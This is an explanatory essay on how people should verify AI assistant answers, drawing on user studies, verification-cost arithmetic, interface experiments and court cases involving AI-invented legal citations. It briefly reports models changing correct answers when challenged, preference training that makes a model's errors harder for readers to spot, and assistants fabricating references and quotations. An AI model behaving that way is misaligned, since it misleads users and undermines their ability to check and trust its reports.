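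As assistants improve, rejecting right answers accounts for a larger share of users' mistakes. People rejected 22 percent of the right answers that came with an explanation but no links, and accepted 83 percent of the wrong ones. At these rates, people given 100 answers by an assistant that is right 85 percent of the time would reject about 19 right answers and accept about 12 wrong ones. Making them more suspicious of all answers could easily do more harm than good. Rejecting a right answer does less harm, though, if it only leads the user to look elsewhere and find the same answer.

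The rate at which people reject correct answers varies widely between studies. In the small study with ChatGPT, people rejected only one of 34 initially correct answers. The high rates for Theta may be partly due to the surprising facts, since a true answer that sounds false is easy to doubt.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar problem among sceptical users. People who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped when the chatbot was wrong, but they also rejected correct answers and got slightly fewer questions right overall. Their suspicion was reasonable, since several of the questions were ones that chatbots often get wrong, but it was too general to be useful.

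### Users who sort answers well

People who know the subject do better than the averages suggest. When Palod and colleagues showed people only the model's answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80 percent of answers correctly, compared with 47 percent for those who had no idea how to solve the problem. A user in the translator's position belongs to the second group.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, users who visited more ordinary websites did not tend to get more answers right, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which web pages disagree. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, in a 2001 study, but many pages name the elephants in a better-known study from 2006. Someone who searched for a page that agreed with the chatbot could easily find one.

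People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but individuals did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual. The users' habits or knowledge may therefore matter more than the tools.

Yazan and colleagues also measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms related to AI and chatbots. People with higher scores were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and showed no clear sign of doing worse when it was right. They didn't check significantly more often, so the researchers suggest that they were better at judging what they found. This is encouraging for the translator, who can learn how chatbots fail much more easily than she can learn Canadian tax law, though the study doesn't show that teaching people about chatbots would have the same effect.

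## Ways of working that make partial reliability tolerable

A user who knows how chatbots fail can work in ways that reduce the harm. She can choose what to ask, where to look afterwards and which claims to check first. These habits don't make the assistant more accurate, and each can fail in its own way.

### Questions whose answers are easy to test

A maze can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a drawn path by following it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this example to explain when AI advice helps. A person told only that a maze has a way out must either trust the AI system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check it and needs to solve the maze only if the path is wrong.

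Even a very unreliable assistant is useful if people can recognise its right answers. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, someone sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80 percent of the time. An AI system is right only 10 percent of the time, but the person can always tell when it is. By accepting the AI's right answers and ignoring the rest, the person raises their accuracy to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

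The translator can sometimes replace a question she can't test with one she can. She can't judge a withholding rate given on its own. But if she asks which form a self-employed foreigner should send the client, she can look the form up on the tax authority's website and read who it is for. If she asks for a spreadsheet formula that calculates the tax, she can try it on an old invoice whose total she knows.

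Some tests can show that an answer is wrong but not that there is no right answer. A path that runs through a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, if the form is for companies, there may be another one for freelancers. Questions about the best option are harder to check. If a maze has three exits and the AI draws a path to the one it calls nearest, Fok and Weld expect that the path wouldn't help much, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A translator who asks which of three exemptions would save her the most money has the same problem.

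### Answers as leads to a source

When the translator can't test an answer, she can use it to find a source and rely on that instead. The assistant gives her the search terms she lacked, such as the name of the treaty or the official term for her kind of income. If the lead is wrong, she loses a few minutes of searching rather than the money a wrong invoice would cost her.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers work this way. Each thought aloud while spending half an hour on their own research task with an AI tool they had chosen. One was collecting ideas about race and feminist movements when ChatGPT suggested intersectionality. She already knew the term and planned to look up the scholarship on it in a digital library.

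Some leads were useless. A researcher in a new field asked for sources three times and got invented references, along with the same two partly relevant links. Others found real papers with promising titles that didn't support the claim. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance" and think the assistants strengthened it by paraphrasing the question at the start of their answers. A wrong description can also make a user discard a good source. One researcher rejected a paper because the tool had mislabelled it as a systematic review, which he didn't want.

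The habit works only if the user follows the lead. Several of the researchers put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the need may never arise. Even if it does, the user may have forgotten by then that the belief came from an assistant.

### The exact passage

When an assistant supports a claim with only a link to a long document, the user still has to do most of the work of checking it. She can check faster by asking for the exact sentence that supports the claim, then searching the document to confirm that the sentence is there and that it means what the assistant claims.

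Searching a source for a phrase from the assistant's answer is quick, but it can miss a passage that is there. One of the 16 researchers searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's answer, and found nothing until she removed the word "theory". Other searches failed because the assistant had rephrased the source, so a short, distinctive search term, such as a number, is safer. The same researcher later found that a quotation combined parts of two separate sentences. She accepted it and didn't check the next two, although one acceptable quotation is little evidence that the next is accurate.

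Citations fail often enough to make this worthwhile. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) cites research from 2025 in which about 25 percent of ChatGPT's citations didn't support the answer. Newer models added unsupported content to summaries at the lower rates mentioned earlier, 3 to 7 percent, but they were given the right document. An assistant that searches the web can also pick the wrong page.

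Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when sources came with them, but many people never open the links. Sohn and colleagues tested whether a hedge would get people to look more often. They gave six people quiz answers with a source button, and half of the sources were unrelated to the answer. The participants opened 30 percent of the sources when the answer had no hedge and 70 percent when it began with "I'm not sure", the wording Kim and colleagues had tried on medical questions. After looking, they accepted 58 percent of the answers with a matching source and 16 percent of those with an unrelated one.

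The second result needs caution, and not only because of the tiny sample. The study's figures imply that people who did not open the source accepted 99 percent of the answers with a mismatched source and 62 percent of those with a matching one. They couldn't have known which sources matched, so something else must have differed between the groups. Half of the answers were right with either kind of source. A failed citation shows that a claim lacks support, but the claim may still be true.

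A passage can also be genuine but the wrong one. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an answer based on retrieved facts can fail. The answer may misstate what the system retrieved, the system may have retrieved the wrong things, or the source itself may be wrong or incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a food-science assistant why spinach is good for gout, and the system looks up gout but not spinach. Comparing the answer with the retrieved facts would not reveal that omission. Similarly, the translator could be given a correctly quoted rate from a section about companies, so she should read the heading and the date as well as the sentence.

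### Stakes first, then a random sample

The translator doesn't have time to check every passage in a long document. As in the earlier calculations, she should check a claim when the expected loss a check prevents is worth more than the time the check takes. That usually means starting with the few claims that could lose someone money.

She can estimate how reliable the remaining claims are by checking a random sample, but this is a poor way to find individual errors. If a share *e* of the claims is wrong, *n* random checks will miss every error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 5 percent are wrong and she checks 20, that probability is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The table also shows the error rate that she can rule out with 95 percent confidence if she finds no errors in her sample.

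| Random checks, all clean | Chance of this if 5% of claims are wrong | Error rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | above 26% |
| 20 | 36% | above 14% |
| 30 | 21% | above 10% |
| 60 | 5% | above 5% |

Checking 30 claims at two minutes each would take an hour, and even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent. Sampling works a little better on a short document, because each check also leaves fewer claims unchecked. If two of 40 claims are wrong, checking 20 at random misses both 24 percent of the time.

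Checking a small sample of claims is a good way to expose a very bad document. If 30 percent of the claims are wrong, five random checks will find at least one error 83 percent of the time. The sample has to be random, because claims that the user picks for looking suspicious or being easy to look up don't show how accurate the others are.

If one claim in a sample of ten is wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Errors often repeat within a document, as in the investment memo on Home Depot, so the user should next check the claims that share a source or a subject with the wrong one.

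### A second answer or a second model

Asking a second model the same question takes seconds and needs no knowledge of the subject. If two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of questions. They will disagree on 18 percent, and the user can look further into those. Even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, an answer they agree on will be wrong only 1.2 percent of the time (0.01/0.82).

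Models that learned from much of the same text don't make independent errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes. Both are then wrong on 5 percent of questions, and 5.6 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong (0.05/0.90). Checking for agreement roughly halves the error rate in this case, but would cut it to about an eighth if the errors were independent.

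In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used published results from many models to measure how often errors coincide. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved maths problems in 27 percent of its attempts. If those attempts had been independent, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer on 96 percent of the problems. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

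Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had trouble with many of the same problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models' attempts raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

Asking models to judge an answer has the same weakness. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, each judged by eight AI models. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight accepted the answer. Using a majority vote of nine instead of one judge's opinion raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A majority vote reinforces the more common verdict, so it helps only when most judges detect the error.

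These tests used older models and mostly mathematics, so the exact figures don't apply to the translator's tax question. But an outdated rate is the kind of error two models would share, because the old figure appears in both models' training data. She would learn more from an assistant that has to open the current treaty page than from a second assistant answering from memory.

Asking the same assistant again works best in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer. Passi and colleagues reported that models often change correct answers when challenged, so such a change is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

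### From cheap checks to expensive ones

The translator can combine quick, unreliable checks with slow, reliable ones. She might first open the link and look for the rate. If the page is current and clearly covers freelancers, she uses the rate. If the page doesn't mention the rate, she discards the answer. If the result is unclear, for example because the page is undated, she writes to the client's accountant.

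*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes an automated procedure of this kind. The system sends each answer to one of two small AI checkers, which cost 10 and 20 percent as much as the expensive check. It combines the checker's score with how often other attempts at the same question gave the same answer. Answers with high combined scores are accepted, those with low scores are rejected, and the rest go to the expensive check. The system also learns which checker does better on the questions currently arriving.

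The system also sends a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected answers for the thorough check. Without these audits, wrongly accepted answers would go undetected, because only answers already flagged as doubtful would be checked thoroughly. Similarly, the translator could occasionally ask the accountant about a rate that passed her quick check.

On trivia questions, the system cost 28 percent as much as sending every answer for the expensive check. It accepted 20 percent of the wrong answers, the limit Hajihashemi and Shen had set. Procedures that used only one of the small checkers accepted 40 and 33 percent, and cost slightly more. But the new system rejected 20 percent of the right answers, compared with 4 and 17 percent for the others. The average of its two error rates was therefore 20 percent, only slightly below the better single checker's 22 percent. The expensive check was itself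 an AI model, GPT-4o, so these figures would miss any mistake it shared with the small checkers.

Rejecting right answers matters most when the user has no replacement. Iyengar studied AI agents that fix software bugs, with another model screening each fix. When an agent had only one attempt, screening lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it rejected good fixes with no replacements. For the same reason, a user who gets an unclear result from a quick check should try a better check, if there is one, before giving up on the answer.

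### Pauses, disclaimers and highlights

Some of this discipline can come from the software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept AI advice. Such a design might delay the advice or ask for the person's own answer first. In the experiment, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people trusted and liked them less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

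A pause gives people time but no new information. Someone with no idea of the Canadian rate will still have none after 30 seconds. VArify, the food-science system, therefore uses the pause to show the retrieved evidence before the answer. Some of the six researchers who tried it used the evidence to trace mistakes to their origin. Lee and colleagues also found that users can't notice a fact is missing when it is in neither the retrieved evidence nor their own knowledge.

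Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three lighter designs. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by eye. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The law-school advice was wrong half of the time. One group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

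- **Disclaimer:** every answer ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left people to draw the conclusion.

Across all groups, accuracy on the law-school questions rose from 36.0 to 46.1 percent after the advice. It would have reached 62.1 percent if people had always sided with whoever was right, so they got less than half of the possible gain. None of the three designs significantly changed final accuracy. All of them tended to make people accept less wrong advice, but highlighting and implicit answers also seemed to make them accept less right advice. Implicit answers also took considerably longer to read.

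Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow the advice, and only on the law-school questions. Each participant saw it just four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They left out factual questions because people can't work out the answers by reasoning. A reminder to think harder may therefore do much less for the translator, who needs a fact.

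Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, did test facts. They showed 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43 percent of the individual facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was true, and they could open the Wikipedia article if they wanted to. Each group saw the doubtful parts of the biographies in a different way:

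| Treatment of the text | Correct judgements | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed, with a mark | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts replaced with vaguer wording | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the doubtful parts worked significantly better than highlighting them, though the advantage over leaving the text alone could be due to chance. The low figure for highlighting is surprising, but people may have felt that the colours made it unnecessary to check for themselves. The lower share who opened the article would fit this explanation, though that difference could also be due to chance.

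The experiment tested hiding claims under the best possible conditions, because people, not software, had labelled the facts as right or wrong, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. Suppose that 10 claims out of 100 are wrong, and a real detector removes seven of them along with nine right ones. The reader is left with 84 claims, of which 3.6 percent are wrong, and doesn't know that nine of the missing claims were true. Vague wording is harder to get wrong, but it can be less useful. The translator can't write "a reduced rate may apply" on an invoice in place of "10 percent".

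Software can also show users in advance where a model tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, suggest that such descriptions should be actionable, simple and limited to failures that are common or serious. A useful one for the translator might read: "Often gives last year's withholding rates; check the year on the official page." She would then know which answers to doubt and what to do about them, which she could not learn from a general disclaimer. However, someone has to measure the failures first, and again when the model changes.

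### Explanations that make errors visible

Fok and Weld apply the lesson of the maze to explanations in general. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For example, if an assistant says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. But when an assistant calls a film review positive and highlights the compliments, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

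Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps people only when it lets them verify the answer. They tested this view against 29 comparisons from earlier studies, asking whether people with AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three, people also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. These results fit the view closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. The evidence would be stronger if someone had classified them without knowing how each study turned out.

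Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned the idea into a measure called error verifiability. A reader judges whether an answer is right, first from the answer alone and then with the model's explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was. The score is the average accuracy of the second judgement across the four groups, with each group counting equally:

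v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Weighting the four groups equally prevents a reader from scoring well by simply trusting a good model. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time. But that reader scores 100 percent on the two groups of right answers and zero on the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

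Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score lowest, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. That may be partly because strong models fail on harder questions. But training a single model on people's preferences also made its errors harder to spot. One group of wrong answers to school maths problems had misled readers before they saw an explanation. On these, readers' accuracy with the explanation fell from 72 to 60 percent after the training.

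Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style gave inconsistent results. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least sure of worked no better than adding them to every answer. Comparing several attempts and pointing out where they disagreed helped with maths, but not reliably with factual questions. For those, it helped to have a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. Scores rose by only 0.03 to 0.09 from starting scores of 0.63 to 0.69, so a lot of errors still got through.

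Most of the readers in these tests were AI models. Zhu and colleagues compared the models with 19 students on maths problems and found moderate agreement, but did not make the same comparison for factual claims. The students judged 84 percent of the answers correctly without explanations and 81 percent with them. For factual claims, the results suggest that the translator should spend less effort asking for a better explanation and more effort getting information from outside the model.

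### A 40-claim briefing and 25 minutes to check it

Suppose a Canadian client who makes heat pumps asks the translator for a two-page briefing on selling them in Portugal. The translator knows nothing about heat pumps. An AI assistant writes a draft with 40 factual claims, and she has 25 minutes to check it. If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the draft will contain two errors on average, and there is an 87 percent chance of at least one. At two minutes per claim, she could check only the first 12.

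She spends the first three minutes sorting the claims instead. Seven could lead the client to spend or lose money. Five describe a government grant: that it is open, its deadline, its maximum amount, who can apply and how efficient the pump must be. The other two are the sales tax rate and a rule that only certified installers may fit the pumps. She deletes ten claims the client doesn't need, such as the country's rank in European sales. The remaining 23 are background.

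She starts with the grant, because one official page should cover all five claims. Finding and reading it takes her five minutes. Four of the claims are right, but the maximum amount comes from last year's programme, so she corrects it. She then confirms the sales tax rate in two minutes, on a page with this year's date.

The installer rule is harder to check. The assistant's link leads to a page about heat pumps that doesn't mention certification. She spends two minutes asking for the exact passage and searching for it, but finds nothing. A second model's answer supports the rule but cites the same page, so she gives it little weight. After five more minutes on official websites, she stops. The rule may well exist, and deleting the claim could leave the client with an illegal installation, so she keeps it and marks it as unconfirmed.

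She has eight minutes left, enough to check four background claims, which she picks at random. All four are right. If 5 percent of the background claims were wrong, four checks would still find no errors about 81 percent of the time, so this doesn't show that the other 19 are right. But if half were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be only about 6 percent. She can be fairly confident that the background isn't badly wrong, though at a 5 percent error rate she should still expect about one mistake in the 19 unchecked claims.

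She leaves those claims in because an error in them would do little harm. She adds a note above them saying that an AI assistant drafted the section and that she checked four of its 23 claims. She writes next to the installer rule, "Not confirmed. Ask the Portuguese energy agency before hiring anyone."

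## What happens when checking is skipped

The translator told her client which claims she had not confirmed, but most people who pass on an AI answer don't say whether they checked it. This makes it hard to see in everyday use how skipping the check hurts them. Experiments can measure the harm because the researchers decide when the assistant is wrong.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

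In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The table covers all the puzzles, including those on which people could have asked the chatbot but didn't:

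| | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People therefore gained 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. If it is right with probability *p*, their average accuracy is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent, which is above the 45.8 percent they scored without it whenever *p* is more than about 36 percent. With a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time, they would get 65 percent of the puzzles right, even if they accepted four out of five of its wrong answers.

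This calculation depends on people treating a more accurate chatbot in the same way. If they did, they would fail to solve about 35 puzzles in 100. The chatbot would have had the right answer to 25 of those, but in most cases people would never have asked it. At that level of accuracy, using the chatbot too little would do more harm than believing its mistakes.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how much people surrendered, because many would have chosen the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" on the screen hasn't given up a better answer. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm, but it is averaged over all the puzzles. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of them, so the loss on those was probably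 nearer 27 points.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Yet anyone who can add could have checked the answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball in seconds, which is less time than the translator would need to look up a treaty rate.

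Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments cleanly demonstrate the effect but do not show all the ways people use AI. He added that using AI can improve judgement in many settings, which is consistent with the break-even point of 36 percent.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers. The translator's most useful response to a tax question may be to admit that she doesn't know, because then she will ask her client. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know when an assistant offers them an answer.

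In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that web pages rarely mention and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all the questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 3 percent. Across the experiments where no money was at stake, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

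The share of questions people got right fell by 18 percentage points, which shows that they gave up right answers of their own as well as using the AI's answers to fill gaps in their knowledge. Filling gaps alone would not have lowered their score.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone who had found chatbots usually right may have been following a reasonable strategy that happened to fail here. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent. If it does, most of the answers that replace them will be correct.

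The result matters most for questions about things the model doesn't know, because a user who would have admitted ignorance instead gets a wrong answer and feels sure of it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

### What money and feedback changed

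In three of the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" neither earned nor lost money, so participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50 percent sure. The table shows results from the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of these rules before every question and could choose whether to ask the AI. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

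| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% | – |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6.0 cents |

With money at stake, people asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still answered far too often. Those with access to the AI lost 6 cents per question, while those without it nearly broke even. Larger stakes might have made people more careful, so a result with 10 cents at stake doesn't show how someone would treat a tax bill.

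In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92 percent compared with 88. It is unusual for people to both reject more wrong answers and follow more right ones, since most of the warnings and highlights in the previous section made people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike.

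The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If the feedback produced most of the benefit, the translator can't expect the same improvement, because she may not learn for months, or ever, that a rate was wrong.

The careful participants also needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. Without the chatbot, 64 percent of them solved their puzzle, compared with 42 percent of the others. By the same calculation as before, the others would benefit if the chatbot was right more than about 31 percent of the time, while the careful group would benefit only if it was right more than 53 percent of the time. These figures are rough because each person tried only one puzzle without the chatbot.

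### Why checking fades as assistants improve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in factories and aircraft. She argued that automating a job leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly. She cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

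People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They seem to have learned that there was usually nothing to find and so stopped looking sooner.

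Suppose the translator checks 1,000 claims and misses errors at the same rates:

| Claims that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 claims | Errors left if she checks | Errors left if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 10 |

A better assistant can leave her with fewer errors even if she becomes worse at spotting them. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and she stops checking altogether, she ends up with 10 errors instead of 16. But if she stops when the rate has fallen only to 5 percent, she ends up with 50. To be no worse off than before, she would have to keep checking until the rate fell to 1.6 percent.

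Searching a picture for a tool is most like scanning a draft for anything odd. The rarity of errors should be less of a problem when readers compare one claim with one passage, because they know what to look for each time. The larger danger there is that they stop making the comparisons.

People have an understandable reason to stop checking. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, 20 checks in a row have a 67 percent chance of finding nothing. Finding an error also takes more work as errors become rarer. The translator's 10-minute check from the earlier calculations catches 90 percent of errors. If 8 percent of the answers are wrong, she finds an error about every 14 checks, or a little over two hours of work. If 0.5 percent are wrong, it takes her about 222 checks, or 37 hours.

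Sometimes she would be right to stop checking. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, by the earlier cut-offs, she should use an answer unchecked if a mistake would lose her 20 hours, and check it if a mistake would lose her 100. But she may get used to skipping the check on invoices and then skip it on the five-year contract.

Researchers do not yet know how quickly chatbot users lose the habit of checking answers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research which found that people scrutinised older automated aids less as their trust grew, and that making people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance. Shaw and Nave studied participants who encountered the chatbot only once, and they leave the effect of repeated use to future studies.

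### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best public record of what happens outside the laboratory when people don't check AI answers. Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's documents, and judges record their findings in writing.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth-quarter count was 117 by then. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He doesn't think the total is very large, "all things considered".

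He may be right about the improvement, but the database can't establish it. The counts for recent quarters may still grow as he finds more decisions. Invented cases are also easier to catch than misdescriptions of real ones. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. Few of those arguments are likely to appear in a list of fake citations.

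The total includes people who represented themselves and entries that record only a warning, so it isn't a count of punished lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. People representing themselves had relied on the invented material in 885 of them. Lawyers were involved in 587, of which 361 dated from 2026, compared with 207 from the whole of 2025. Charlotin says he doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court documents, so his count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

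Among the American entries that involved lawyers and a payment, the median payment was $3,000. Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and needs eight hours to check 25 citations, as in the LLRX example, so the check takes $2,400 of her time. If a $3,000 payment were the only risk, checking would be worthwhile only if skipping it led to that payment at least 80 percent of the time. Most of her motivation to check must come from other things, such as her duty to the client or the risk of suspension.

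Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A longer-running British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

In one British case, a senior prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. According to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search. The case resembles the experiment in which advice appeared automatically.

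### A real case, wrongly described

A lawyer who checked only that each cited case exists would have missed one of the errors in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs' brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* (2002) for the principle that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake in its success. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not state that principle.

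In January 2026, the other side pointed out false citations and quotations in the brief. The next day, the lawyer who had signed it admitted he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks around some of the false statements but kept the statements. He then complained that his opponents should have raised the errors with him before telling the court. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the judge, replied in July that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations.

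Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used. The firm required experienced lawyers to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations in his brief, but he filed it without reviewing their work. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

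A single case can show how three people handle a citation without any of them catching the error. A junior colleague may assume the senior lawyer will read the cases, while the senior lawyer assumes the junior colleague already has. One such case can't show that training is useless, since nobody hears about the errors training prevents.

Two federal appeals courts penalized lawyers for similar mistakes in 2026. The Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill's summaries, both courts might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what went wrong. Someone who skipped a check can still limit the damage by admitting it promptly and then reading the source.

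### Consultants' reports and scientific papers

Most documents don't get the close reading that opposing lawyers give court filings. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Its report, which reviewed a system for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

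Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem partly because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Most readers, including the officials who had paid for the report, would not have had that clue. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

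Rudge was less reassured, because several new references had replaced some of the invented ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims were never based on any particular source. If so, Deloitte found its evidence after it had published its conclusions. The conclusions may still be right, but the corrected reference list doesn't show how Deloitte reached them.

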